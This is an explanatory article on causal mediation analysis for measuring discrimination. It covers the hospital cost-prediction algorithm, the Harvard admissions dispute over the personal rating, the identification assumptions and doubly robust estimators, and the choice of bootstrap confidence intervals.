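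For the automatic step, a mediation analysis with the score as mediator would give a direct effect of zero, because that step depended only on the score. Yet when the researchers simulated a rule under which Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A version they developed with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and costs reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The remedy was therefore to change what the algorithm predicted. Removing race from the inputs would have had no effect, because they already excluded it.

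That evidence is now more than a decade old, and both the rules and the software have changed since. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals to look for decision tools that use race, sex and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost software had no such input, so it would not have been an obvious candidate for that search. Developers also now build predictions on models trained on entire patient records. Kashyap and colleagues used one of these models to predict heart attacks, lupus and type 2 diabetes. They measured direct, indirect and spurious effects separately and tried several ways of reducing them, but no single method worked best in every case. The newer models have the same weakness in their data as the cost software, because a hospital has data on people only when they come in.

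### The personal rating at Harvard

In the hospital case, the researchers could check the score against the patients' illnesses. In the lawsuit *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the plaintiffs accused the university of penalising Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers rated each applicant's academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities. The central mediator in the case was the personal rating, which covered traits such as likeability, courage and kindness, and nobody had a similar check for it. Among applicants without special connections to the university, 21.3% of White applicants and 17.6% of Asian American applicants received a high personal rating.

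Peter Arcidiacono, the economist who testified for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his model. He later set out the analysis in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022). The raw admission rate was slightly higher for Asian American applicants (5.1%) than for White applicants (4.9%), but the Asian American applicants had much stronger academic records. In the model, which controls for academic results, the other ratings and several hundred further characteristics, being Asian American lowered the chance of admission by about 1 percentage point.

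David Card, the economist who testified for Harvard, argued that any sound model had to include the rating because admissions officers relied on it. In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (2018), he found a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Personal rating | Estimated effect of being Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | Left out | −1.02 points |
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | Included | −0.54 points |
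| Card | Included | −0.05 points |

The personal rating accounts for the change from −1.02 to −0.54. Card's other choices account for the remaining difference from his figure. He estimated each year separately, added controls for parents' occupations, intended careers and staff interviews, and kept recruited athletes, children of alumni and other specially connected applicants in the data.

Arcidiacono and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that race influenced the rating:

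- Asian American applicants were stronger on the observed characteristics that go with high personal ratings, yet received lower ones.
- Alumni interviewers gave high personal scores to almost exactly half of each group.
- Among applicants with equally strong academic records, the order of the racial groups on the personal rating matched their order on Harvard's overall rating, in which the university openly considered race.

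They conclude that the rating is an improper control. They argue that if a court accepted it as a control, any institution could hide discrimination by inventing a rating that marks down the group it wants to exclude.

Card replied that the model of the personal rating lacked the main things officers read when they assign it, including the essay and the full text of the recommendation letters. White applicants did somewhat better on the non-academic measures that the data did contain. Among those with the second-highest academic rating, for example, 42% of White applicants and 38% of Asian American applicants had very strong combined scores from teachers, counsellors and interviewers. The unexplained gap in personal ratings also shrank by nearly 30% when Arcidiacono added background and non-academic ratings to his model, which suggests that adding the essays might shrink it further.

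Card's sharpest criticism was that Arcidiacono interpreted unexplained gaps inconsistently. The same kind of model showed an unexplained advantage for Asian American applicants in the academic and extracurricular ratings, which Arcidiacono attributed to missing information, yet he attributed their disadvantage in the personal rating to bias.

Card also replaced all three ratings with predicted ratings that excluded any effect of race, and still found no significant penalty. This result is weaker evidence against a penalty than it seems, because the procedure removes both the alleged penalty in the personal rating and Asian American applicants' unexplained advantage in the other two. Removing that advantage lowers their ratings and pushes the estimated penalty back towards zero.

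Each economist has identified a real flaw in the other's model. If officers marked Asian American applicants down, including the rating hides that part of the penalty. Leaving it out makes any real difference in essays and letters look like a penalty. In 2019 the trial judge treated both versions as reasonable. In the version of Card's model that the judge preferred, the estimated effect was negative but well under 1 percentage point, and it was statistically significant only without the personal rating.

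The two versions also measure different things. With the rating included, the direct effect describes how the university treated applicants whom its own staff had rated equally. Bias in the rating would be Harvard's bias, so a small effect in that model can't rule out discrimination by Harvard without separate evidence that the rating was fair. Bias in teachers' letters would be closer to systemic discrimination, because it would have arisen before the files reached Harvard. Independent readers could have scored a sample of essays and letters with the signs of race removed, which would have given better evidence of whether the rating was fair than another regression on the same database.

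### Allowing some indirect routes and not others

Few allocations could meet a requirement that all indirect effects be zero; a care programme, for example, would be useless if it ignored illness. US employment law allows for such cases through the business necessity defence, which can permit a practice that disadvantages one group if the employer needs it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) applies this idea to automated predictions. The user decides route by route which effects to remove, and the method calculates how much each removal reduces the gap between groups and increases the prediction error.

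Removing the indirect effect can reduce accuracy much more than removing the direct effect. In their simplest example, removing the direct effect only requires the model to stop using the protected attribute, while removing the indirect effect requires it to ignore the mediator altogether. A lender that ignores credit scores no longer acts on the difference in average scores between Black and White applicants, but it also loses the differences within each group, which help to predict who will repay. Across several real datasets, they found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension.

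A lender could use such figures to argue that credit scores are worth keeping and postcodes are not. But the figures are only as reliable as the outcome variable that the model predicts. Anyone who measured accuracy by costs would have concluded that changing the hospital software to find more of the sick Black patients made it less accurate. Kashyap and colleagues make the related point that some apparent conflicts between fairness and accuracy may come from errors in biased data. The outcome variable therefore also has to pass the tests of relevance and equal measurement before anyone cites a loss of accuracy as a reason to keep a mediator.

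## Assumptions needed to estimate the effects from records

Once an analyst has chosen the mediators, the natural effects still depend on Y(1, M(0)), which combines group 1's decision with group 0's file and so appears in no record. Pearl's mediation formula calculates averages of this kind from records that do exist:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, z] × P(m | a′, z) × P(z)

The sum runs over every level m of the mediator and every combination z of measured background characteristics, such as age. For the care programme, with a = 1 and a′ = 0, the three factors are:

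- E[Y | a, m, z], the approval rate among group 1's applicants with recorded need m and background z
- P(m | a′, z), the share of group 0's applicants with background z whose files show need m
- P(z), the share of all applicants who have background z

The formula applies group 1's approval rates to group 0's files within each background, then averages over the backgrounds. If z is empty, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation, which gave 43% and a natural direct effect of −11 points.

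This calculation is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but its result equals the effect only if several assumptions hold. Most of them concern things the records don't contain.

### Consistency

Consistency means that the recorded decision for a member of group 1 is that person's potential outcome Y(1). It fails when one label covers several things. Suppose the hospital takes group membership from applicants' forms, but its staff react to names. If half of group 1's members have names that staff associate with group 0, the direct effect of −11 could be an average of zero for them and −22 for the other half. The mediator can have the same problem, for example if "high need" sometimes comes from a home visit and sometimes from a phone call, and staff trust the two differently.

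The problem is worse for attributes that nobody can assign. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, study exam questions that disadvantage some groups. They consider it ambiguous to ask how a female test-taker would have done if she had been male. For a maths question about basketball, they would rather ask how she would have done with a typical boy's exposure to sports.

### Hidden common causes

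The formula also requires that z include enough of the common causes of each pair of variables to remove confounding. If the data omit age, the age lender's 15-point gap looks like an effect of race on the decision. Age can also confound the relationship between the attribute and the mediator. Suppose group 0's applicants are older and doctors record more need in older people. Part of the difference between 60% and 40% high need is then due to age, and an analyst who leaves age out will overstate the indirect effect.

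Confounding of the mediator and the decision is easier to miss, because it can distort the results even when the two groups have identical backgrounds. In a version of the care programme example with new numbers, half of the applicants in each group have an advocate, such as a relative who presses doctors to record the applicant's needs and then telephones the hospital. In group 0, doctors record high need for 80% of applicants with an advocate and 40% of those without. In group 1, the figures are 80% and 0%. Hospital staff ignore group membership and approve 50% of high-need and 20% of low-need applicants who have no advocate. Having an advocate raises either rate by 30 percentage points.

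| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high recorded need | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate at high need | 70% | 80% |
| Approval rate at low need | 27.5% | 25% |
| Approval rate overall | 53% | 47% |

The true direct effect is zero and the true indirect effect is −6 points. But an analyst who doesn't know about the advocates gets a direct effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2.5) = +5 points, apparently in favour of group 1, and an indirect effect of −11 points. The error arises because everyone with high recorded need in group 1 has an advocate, compared with two thirds of those in group 0. If the staff had been penalising group 1 by 5 points, the same error would have hidden the penalty.

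### Overlap

Adding advocates to z would fix this in principle. But in these records, 40% of the people without an advocate in group 0 have high recorded need, while nobody without an advocate in group 1 does. The formula therefore requires an approval rate for group 1 applicants with high recorded need and no advocate, and the records contain no such applicants. This violates the assumption of overlap, also called positivity, which is that for every background and level of need the formula uses, the records include some applicants from the group whose approval rate it requires. A regression will still produce a number by extrapolating from other applicants.

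Estimates can also be imprecise when overlap is thin. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimate how errors in oxygen readings affect the use of ventilators for Black and White patients. They weight patients by dividing by estimated probabilities, and warn that small probabilities can make the variance very large. For example, if only 2% of the applicants from a district belong to group 1, each of them is weighted to represent 50 people. Zhang and colleagues rescale the weights to average one, which makes the estimate more stable but doesn't make up for the lack of data on rare kinds of patients.

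### Confounders that the attribute influences

In the earlier example, doctor visits affect both the recorded need and the staff's decision, so they confound the relationship between the mediator and the decision. They are also a consequence of the attribute.

Leaving visits out causes the same problem as with the advocates. Including them in z doesn't work either, because the formula then gives both groups the same mix of visits, which removes one of the ways membership affects the decision. Even perfect data on visits would not be enough, because the natural direct effect, like the effect along A → V → M → Y alone, depends on two visit histories for the same person, one for each group. Each person's records show only one, and the two are probably related, since someone who avoids doctors as a member of one group would tend to avoid them as a member of the other.

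The review *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* says that research on health inequalities can rarely assume that such confounders are absent, because socio-economic circumstances affect almost all aspects of life. Khan and colleagues, who study insurance status and access to liver transplants, name transport and health literacy as possible examples but had no data on either.

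One way out is to treat visits and recorded need as a joint mediator and estimate only the direct effect that bypasses both. Another is to estimate the effect along a route that avoids the conflict. Zhang and colleagues use a version of the formula with two mediators, where v is the oxygen readings and w is the other measurements taken after admission:

Σ E[Y | a, w, v, z] × P(v | a′, w, z) × P(w | a, z) × P(z)

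Only the oxygen readings switch to the other group's distribution, so the formula needs only one set of other measurements for each person. But a hidden common cause of v and w would invalidate this formula too.

### The cross-world assumption

Even with all these conditions in place, the formula needs one more. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) locates it in the derivation. To average Y(a, M(a′)), we need to know how often each value of M(a′) occurs together with each value of Y(a, m) in the same person. When a and a′ differ, the records carry no information about that. The usual solution is to assume that the two are independent among people with the same background:

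Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | z

The joint probability is then the product of two probabilities that the analyst can estimate separately. The condition is called cross-world independence because it relates decisions about a person in a world where they belong to one group to their file in a world where they belong to the other.

The original care-programme numbers can illustrate how this assumption fails. Suppose half of the applicants are persistent. In group 0, doctors record high need for 80% of persistent applicants and 40% of the rest. In group 1, they record it for 40% of both. The hospital's staff ignore persistence in group 0, but in group 1 they take it as a sign that high need has been exaggerated. Among group 1 applicants with recorded high need, they therefore approve 30% of those who are persistent and 80% of those who are not. Among group 1 applicants with recorded low need, they approve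 25% of both.

These numbers reproduce the original table exactly, with high need at 60% and 40% and approval rates of 70%, 30%, 55% and 25%. There is no ordinary confounding, because persistence affects only recorded need in group 0 and only the decision in group 1. But the people who would have had high recorded need in group 0 are disproportionately the ones staff would distrust in group 1. The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is 29% for persistent people and 47% for the rest, or 38% overall. The natural direct effect is therefore −16 points, but the formula gives −11.

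An analyst who recorded persistence and included it in z would get the right answer, but the original table gives no reason to look for it. An experiment wouldn't reveal it either. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, consider a trial that randomises both the attribute and the mediator, which in the care programme would produce the same four approval rates as the records. To observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, researchers would have to put a person through the process as a member of group 0, note the recorded need, return them to their original state, and put them through again as a member of group 1 with that need on file, which is hardly ever possible.

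Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe the same pattern in a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life through its effect on walking speed. They imagine a gene that slows walking only in people who don't have the operation and worsens scarring only in people who do. The gene would bias the study, even though ordinary checks for confounding would not detect a problem.

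They recommend reporting the range of direct effects that remain possible without the cross-world assumption. For a yes-or-no mediator and decision, the range comes from the largest and smallest possible overlaps between the people who would have each level of need in group 0 and the people whom staff would approve at that level in group 1. In the care programme:

- At high need, 60% would have that file and 55% would get approval, so between 15% and 55% of people fall into both categories.
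- At low need, the figures are 40% and 25%, so between 0% and 25% fall into both.

The average of Y(1, M(0)) therefore lies between 15% and 80%, and the natural direct effect between −39 and +26 percentage points. A larger sample would not narrow this range. The extremes would require very odd behaviour, but the records alone do not establish even whether the effect is positive or negative.

### Splitting the attribute in two

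Robins and colleagues respond by changing the question to one that a future experiment could answer. In their main example, they suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other components of cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking. Existing data contain only people exposed to both nicotine and the other components, or to neither. The mediation formula still predicts the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, provided that no unmeasured factor confounds the relationship between blood pressure and heart attacks. A trial can test this prediction once such cigarettes exist.

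In the care programme, the two components could be the group marker that the doctor sees and the group marker that the hospital's staff see. Y(1, M(0)) then corresponds to the decision about a person whom the doctor sees as a member of group 0 and the staff see as a member of group 1. If people's persistence works as described above, an experiment that switched the markers separately would reveal the problem, because it would find an approval rate of 38% where the formula predicts 43%. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), these "separable" effects need only assumptions within a single world, though a hypothetical one where someone can change the two components separately.

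This approach requires splitting the attribute into two markers, one seen by the doctor and one seen by the staff. The doctor's marker must influence the decision only through recorded need, and the staff's marker must not influence recorded need. Group membership may also affect people's health through housing or income, and changing a marker on a form would not remove that effect.

Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, apply the idea to hiring. They distinguish an applicant's race from the race stated on the form, and ask how many people a company would hire if everyone stated that they were White. The mediator is whether the applicant gets an interview. Considering stated race instead of actual race avoids having to say what it would mean to change a person's race. But it requires that race affect invitations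 only through what the form states, which is doubtful if recruiters also read names and addresses. The method also assumes that stated race matches actual race for everyone in the data, which fits poorly with the paper's motivation, evidence that some applicants already remove signs of their race from their résumés.

### What interventional effects relax

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins took a different approach in 2014. They showed that interventional effects can be calculated even when the attribute influences a confounder of the mediator and the decision. With visits written as v, the average decision is

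E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, v, z] × P(v | a, z) × P(m | a′, z) × P(z)

In interventional effects, visits follow the pattern of group a, and recorded need is drawn from the files of group a′ without regard to the person's visits. The definition doesn't use any person's own M(a′), so the cross-world assumption is unnecessary. In the example with persistent applicants, −11 is the correct value of the interventional direct effect if the draw comes from group 0 as a whole, even though the natural direct effect is −16.

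The records must still contain the visits, along with every other important common cause of the mediator and the decision. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a mortgage study that relies on interventional effects, argues that these effects can be estimated despite unmeasured confounders of this kind. The advocates are a counterexample. They satisfy the study's stated conditions because they are equally common in both groups. The interventional direct effect is zero because staff ignore group membership, but the formula gives +5. A random draw changes the effect being estimated, but the approval rates at each level of need still come from real applicants, whose need was not randomly assigned.

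*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows formally that an interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even when the mediator transmits no effect for any individual. For example, suppose belonging to group 1 causes half of its members to use a free clinic, where doctors record high need for only 20% of patients. Ordinary doctors record high need for 60% of patients, regardless of group. The hospital decides on the free clinic's patients by interview and ignores their recorded need. Among all other patients, it approves 70% of those with high recorded need and 30% of those with low recorded need.

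Group membership changed recorded need only for people whose need the hospital ignores, so nobody loses a place because of that change. But the share of group 1 with high recorded need is 40%, and the random draw gives some of the free clinic's low values to patients of ordinary doctors, whose approval rate falls by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. These patients are half of the group, so the interventional indirect effect is −4 points. This effect comes from randomly reassigning recorded values, so it would be wrong to report it as places lost through under-recording.

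### Selection into the records

Records often leave out some of the people who wanted the good, although we have assumed so far that they cover everyone. For example, a transplant clinic decides only about patients who complete a long evaluation, and those with little money or no transport are more likely to drop out. This causes selection bias if the patients who remain differ from those who left in ways that matter for the effects.

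Suppose half of the people referred to the care programme live alone. The direct effect of group membership is −20 points for them and −2 for people who live with family, so the average is −11. If 20% of those who live alone and 80% of the rest complete the application, only a fifth of the completed files come from people living alone. An analyst who uses only those files gets 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−2) = −5.6 points, about half the true average.

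Khan and colleagues repair the formula with baseline data on everyone referred. They divide the background characteristics into z₁, which the clinic has for everyone, and z₂, which it has only for those who finish. S = 1 marks the people who finish:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, z₁, z₂, S=1] × P(m | a′, z₁, z₂, S=1) × P(z₂ | z₁, S=1) × P(z₁)

Every factor except the last is estimated from the completed files. The last factor restores the mix of people originally referred. To apply it, the analyst gives each completed file the weight P(S=1) / P(S=1 | z₁). In the example, half of all people finish, so a file from someone living alone counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and a file from someone living with family counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the estimated direct effect returns to −11.

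Khan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the answer. They assigned the attribute A at random, drew a background characteristic C with an average of zero, and generated the mediator and a continuous outcome as follows:

M = A + C + noise

Y = 0.5A + M + 2MA + 0.5C + noise

For each person, the direct effect is 0.5 + 2 × M(0). Since M(0) averages zero, the true natural direct effect is 0.5. The indirect effect is 3 for everyone. People with higher C were more likely to enter the sample. The researchers varied the strength of this selection from none to strong and simulated 500 datasets at each setting.

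As selection strengthened, the unadjusted estimate of the direct effect moved further from the true value of 0.5, while the reweighted estimate remained accurate. This bias follows from the equations, because selection raises the average of C in the sample, which raises the average of M(0). At the strongest setting, C averages about 0.6 among those selected, which implies an unadjusted direct effect of about 1.7. Both methods estimated the indirect effect correctly because it doesn't depend on C, so the estimate of one effect can be biased even when the estimate of the other is not.

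In the real data on liver transplants, reweighting for age, sex, race or ethnicity, and neighbourhood deprivation barely changed the estimates. This suggests that selection on those characteristics caused little bias, but it doesn't rule out bias from selection on anything else. If some patients gave up because a social worker had hinted that the committee would refuse them, those who stayed would have had better prospects than those who left, even among patients who shared all these characteristics, and the weights would not correct for that difference.

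## Estimating the effects and reading the bootstrap

An analyst can work out the care programme's effects by hand because the example has two levels of need and no background characteristics. If the data also include age, sex, diagnosis and district, the mediation formula requires approval rates for thousands of combinations, many of which contain no applicants. Analysts therefore fit models that use information from similar applicants. The methods below differ in what they model, but they all estimate the average of Y(1, M(0)), which was 43% in the original example.

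### From two regressions to doubly robust estimators

The oldest method, the product of coefficients, uses two linear regressions:

M = β₀ + β₁A + noise

Y = γ₀ + γ₁A + γ₂M + noise

The direct effect is γ₁ and the indirect effect is β₁ × γ₂. In the care programme, with equal numbers in each group, β₁ is −0.20 and γ₂ is 0.35, so the indirect effect is −7 percentage points and the direct effect is −10. They add up to the correct total of −17, but they match neither of the correct pairs of direct and indirect effects (−11 and −6, or −9 and −8). The second regression has a single coefficient for group membership, so it averages a penalty of 15 points at high need and 5 points at low need. Adding an interaction term, A × M, and using all the coefficients gives the correct figures.

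Yes-or-no decisions cause another problem. Analysts usually model them with logistic regression, whose coefficients describe odds (approvals divided by refusals). Suppose half of each group has high recorded need. Staff approve 90% of high-need and 50% of low-need applicants in group 0, and 50% and 10% in group 1. Group 0's odds are 9 times group 1's at both levels of need, but only 5.4 times group 1's overall, where the approval rates are 70% and 30%. There is no indirect effect, because recorded need is the same in both groups. But an analyst who compares the group coefficient with and without need in the model will see it change and may mistake the change for an indirect effect. Measuring the effect in percentage points avoids this problem, because the difference is 40 points at each level of need and 40 overall.

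Imputation, also called G-computation, gives effects directly in percentage points. The analyst fits a model of group 1's decisions and applies it to group 0's files, as in the hand calculation that gave 43%. If the mediator is a continuous score, the analyst can also model the score, simulate a value for each person and predict the decision from it.

Weighting starts from group 1's actual decisions instead. Each of that group's files gets the weight P(m | A=0) / P(m | A=1), which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at high need and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 at low need. With 1,000 applicants per group, group 1's 220 approvals at high need count as 330 and its 150 approvals at low need count as 100. The total is 430 out of 1,000, or 43% again. This method requires a good model of the mediator but no model of the decision.

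A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. It imputes with the decision model, then adds the weighted average of that model's errors. If the decision model is so crude that it predicts 37% for everyone in group 1, its errors are +18 points at high need and −12 at low need. With the correct weights, they average 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × (−12) = +6, which brings the estimate back to 43%. If the decision model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero at each level of need, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

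When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends roughly on the product of the two errors, which is smaller than either. Doubly robust estimators therefore work well with machine learning, whose predictions often improve slowly as the data grow. Analysts usually add cross-fitting, in which they split the records into, say, five parts, fit the models on four, and compute the contribution of each person in the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, so that no model makes predictions for people whose records were used to fit it.

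*Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025) compared these families of estimators on simulated data and found that the robust ones did well in most settings. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, imputation from a series of regressions missed the true effect by 15%, compared with 4% for the doubly robust estimators. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) offers both a weighted model and a doubly robust, cross-fitted estimator for decomposing racial differences in survival after intensive care. If the two kinds of estimate disagree on the same records, at least one of the models probably needs to be improved.

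### The bootstrap in five steps

A different set of applicants would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies for this reason. The bootstrap approximates that variation by treating the records as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original records, with replacement, so that some people appear twice or more and others not at all. If the patients come from many hospitals, draw whole hospitals with all their patients.
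2. Refit every model on the new dataset, including the models for the mediator and the weights.
3. Recompute the direct, indirect and total effects.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 2,000. Each repetition gives one replicate of each effect.
5. Sort the replicates of each effect and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 2,000 replicates, these are roughly the 50th and 1,950th values.

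In the care programme with 1,000 people per group, the bootstrap replicates of the natural direct effect centre on −11 points. Their standard deviation, about 2.2, estimates the standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −15.3 to −6.7. If the assumptions hold and researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals (the coverage) would contain the true effect.

Resampling whole hospitals matters because patients at the same hospital face the same staff. Suppose the applicants came from 20 hospitals, each with 50 people from each group, and the hospitals' direct effects varied around −11 points with a standard deviation of 8. As an estimate for hospitals in general, −11 would then have a standard error of about 2.8, but resampling individual patients would still give about 2.2. Resampling patients is reasonable if the question concerns only those 20 hospitals. With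 five or six hospitals, even the hospital-level bootstrap is unreliable because it has so few units to draw from.

### An interval for the wrong quantity

Most statistics software can compute a confidence interval for the mean of a column of numbers. Given the 2,000 bootstrap replicates, it divides their standard deviation by the square root of 2,000 to get a standard error of 0.05, which produces a "95% interval" for the direct effect of −11.1 to −10.9.

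This interval shows only how precisely 2,000 replicates estimate the average of all the replicates that the same records could produce. With 20,000 replicates, it would shrink to between −11.03 and −10.97 without any new data. If researchers repeated the whole study many times with new applicants, intervals calculated this way from 2,000 replicates would contain the true effect only 3% or 4% of the time.

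*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) gives the formula for a normal bootstrap interval, which multiplies the standard deviation of the replicates by 1.96 without dividing it by anything. Analysts can test for the mistake by running ten times as many replicates. A correct interval will barely change, while a mistaken one will shrink by about two thirds. Readers of a published paper can't run that test, but they can ask whether an interval looks too narrow for the number of people in the data. For example, Zhang and colleagues report an interval only 0.2 points wide from data with about 400 Black patients, and do not state how they formed it.

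### Percentile, bias-corrected and normal intervals

The type of interval hardly matters for the direct effect in the care programme, because the bootstrap replicates are close to normally distributed. The replicates for the indirect effect are further from normal. The indirect effect is the product of two estimates (the difference in recorded need and the effect of need on approval), and a product of two normally distributed estimates is not itself normally distributed.

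This is noticeable in small samples. With 100 people per group and estimates equal to the true values, the normal interval for the indirect effect of −6 would run from about −11.7 to −0.3, and the percentile interval from about −12.6 to −1.2. The percentile interval is shifted away from zero because the replicates have a longer tail on that side.

The bias-corrected interval shifts the percentiles when the original estimate is not the median of the replicates. For example, if 46% of the replicates are below the estimate, the analyst uses the 1.5th and 96.1st percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. This correction was once the standard recommendation because it detects real effects more often.

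It also gives more false positives. *Correcting the Bias Correction for the Bootstrap Confidence Interval in Mediation Analysis* (Tibbe and Montoya, 2022) simulated 35 settings in which the true indirect effect was zero, with samples of 25 to 500 people. A 95% interval should exclude zero in 5% of such datasets, and Tibbe and Montoya treated rates between 2.5% and 7.5% as acceptable.

| Interval | Highest false positive rate | Settings above 7.5% | Settings below 2.5% |
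|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 7.2% | 0 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| Bias-corrected | 8.8% | 8 of 35 | 10 of 35 |

When the true indirect effect is zero, its estimates are symmetric around zero, so there is no bias to correct. The bias-corrected bootstrap still adjusts for chance imbalance in the replicates, which moves one end of the interval closer to excluding zero. Tibbe and Montoya review earlier research showing that more resampling does not help. In a follow-up simulation that accounted for the extra false positives, they found that these may be the only reason for the method's greater power.

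Other simulations also support using the percentile interval. *Permutation-based methods for mediation analysis in studies with small sample sizes* compared three bootstrap intervals in four difficult settings. The percentile interval controlled false positives best, and both bias-corrected versions exceeded the intended rate in all four. Tibbe, Montoya and Enders (2022), in *Elevated Type I Error Rates of the Bias-Corrected Bootstrap Confidence Interval*, found even more false positives when analysts combined the correction with multiple imputation, a common way to fill in missing data. The percentile interval is the better default, though in small samples it will miss some real indirect effects.

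### Why the indirect effect has an awkward null hypothesis

The percentile interval is too cautious in some settings because an indirect effect can be zero for different reasons. Group membership may not affect recorded need, recorded need may not affect approval, or both effects may be absent. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (He, Song and Xu, 2023) shows that the ordinary bootstrap fails when both effects are absent.

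Let a be the estimated effect of group on need and b the estimated effect of need on approval. If both true effects are zero, then a and b are pure sampling error, and so the product ab is one small error times another. Each resample adds fresh errors, e and f, to the two estimates, so a replicate differs from the original estimate by

(a + e)(b + f) − ab = af + be + ef

Only the last term behaves like the real sampling error. The other two make the replicates vary too much, so the interval is too wide. In Tibbe and Montoya's simulations of this case, the percentile interval excluded zero in at most 0.4% of datasets, against a target of 5%.

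The adaptive bootstrap first checks whether both effects are too weak to distinguish from zero. If they are, it drops the two unwanted terms; otherwise it proceeds as usual. In simulations with 200 and 500 people, He and colleagues found that the method gave accurate tests in all three cases. Tests from a widely used R package for mediation analysis were too conservative when both effects were zero.

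Geneticists who screen thousands of possible mediators face this case constantly. It should be rarer in studies of discrimination, because analysts usually choose a mediator they know affects the decision. But because it can still occur, a non-significant indirect effect in a small study does not prove that the route is harmless.

### Why the direct effect is harder to detect

*Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* reports that a test of the indirect effect often has much more power than a test of a direct effect of the same size. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect.

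The care programme has the same imbalance. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the direct effect but only 0.9 for the indirect effect. The indirect effect has the smaller error because it multiplies a 20-point difference in recorded need by a 30-point difference in approval. A 1-point error in the first difference changes the product by only 0.3 points, and a 1-point error in the second changes it by only 0.2, whereas errors in the direct effect are not scaled down in this way.

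With 100 people per group, a sample that reproduced the true rates exactly would give these 95% intervals:

| Effect | Estimate | Percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −11 points | about −25 to +3 |
| Indirect | −6 points | about −13 to −1 |

The direct effect is nearly twice as large as the indirect effect, but a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. An analyst who looked only at significance would report that recorded need explains the disparity and that there is no evidence of a direct effect. An institution that wants to rule out unequal treatment therefore has to show that the whole interval for the direct effect is close to zero, which usually takes many more people than finding a significant indirect effect.

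Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, warn against making too much of the extra power gained by testing the indirect effect instead of the total effect. They show that when there is no direct effect, the test of the indirect effect is more powerful unless the attribute and the mediator are very strongly related. But this gain depends on additional assumptions, in particular that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. They also simulated researchers who test for an indirect effect after finding no significant total effect. When the true indirect effect was zero, this strategy could produce far more than 5% false positives. They advise researchers interested in the indirect effect to test it whatever the result for the total effect, and to check how easily an unmeasured common cause could account for it.

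### Proportion mediated

Many papers summarise the split as the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the care programme it is 35% or 47%, depending on the direction. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval around the 35% runs from roughly 25% to 50%.

The ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect becomes useless as the total effect approaches zero. If the indirect effect is −2 points, the ratio is 400% when the total effect is −0.5 points and −400% when it is +0.5. With a standard error of 2.2 points, either total could easily arise by chance, so the bootstrap replicates would include huge positive and huge negative ratios, and their percentiles would be almost uninformative.

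When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the proportion mediated cannot be read as a share, even in an unlimited sample. Suppose staff penalise group 1 by 10 percentage points, but its applicants have more recorded need, which raises their approval rate by 8 points. The total effect is −2 points, and the proportion mediated is 8/(−2), or −400%.

In the simulations in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, intervals for the proportion mediated had poor coverage in some settings, though less often with at least 500 people and a larger direct effect. It's safer to report the direct and indirect effects in percentage points, each with its own interval, and leave out the proportion unless the total effect is clearly different from zero and both effects have the same sign.

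### When the ordinary bootstrap fails with machine learning

Machine-learning methods often choose their settings by cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Tang and Westling (2024), in *Consistency of the bootstrap for asymptotically linear estimators based on machine learning*, explain why this can go wrong in a bootstrap sample. The sample contains duplicates, so copies of the same person's record can end up in both the training and the test data. In five-fold cross-validation, about 55% of the test records have a copy in the training data. A model that has merely memorised its training data will then look accurate.

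Tang and Westling discuss several remedies. The analyst can keep the settings chosen on the original data or, in some cases, the fitted models themselves. A smooth bootstrap draws new records from a smoothed version of the data, so no two are identical. It suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no ones.

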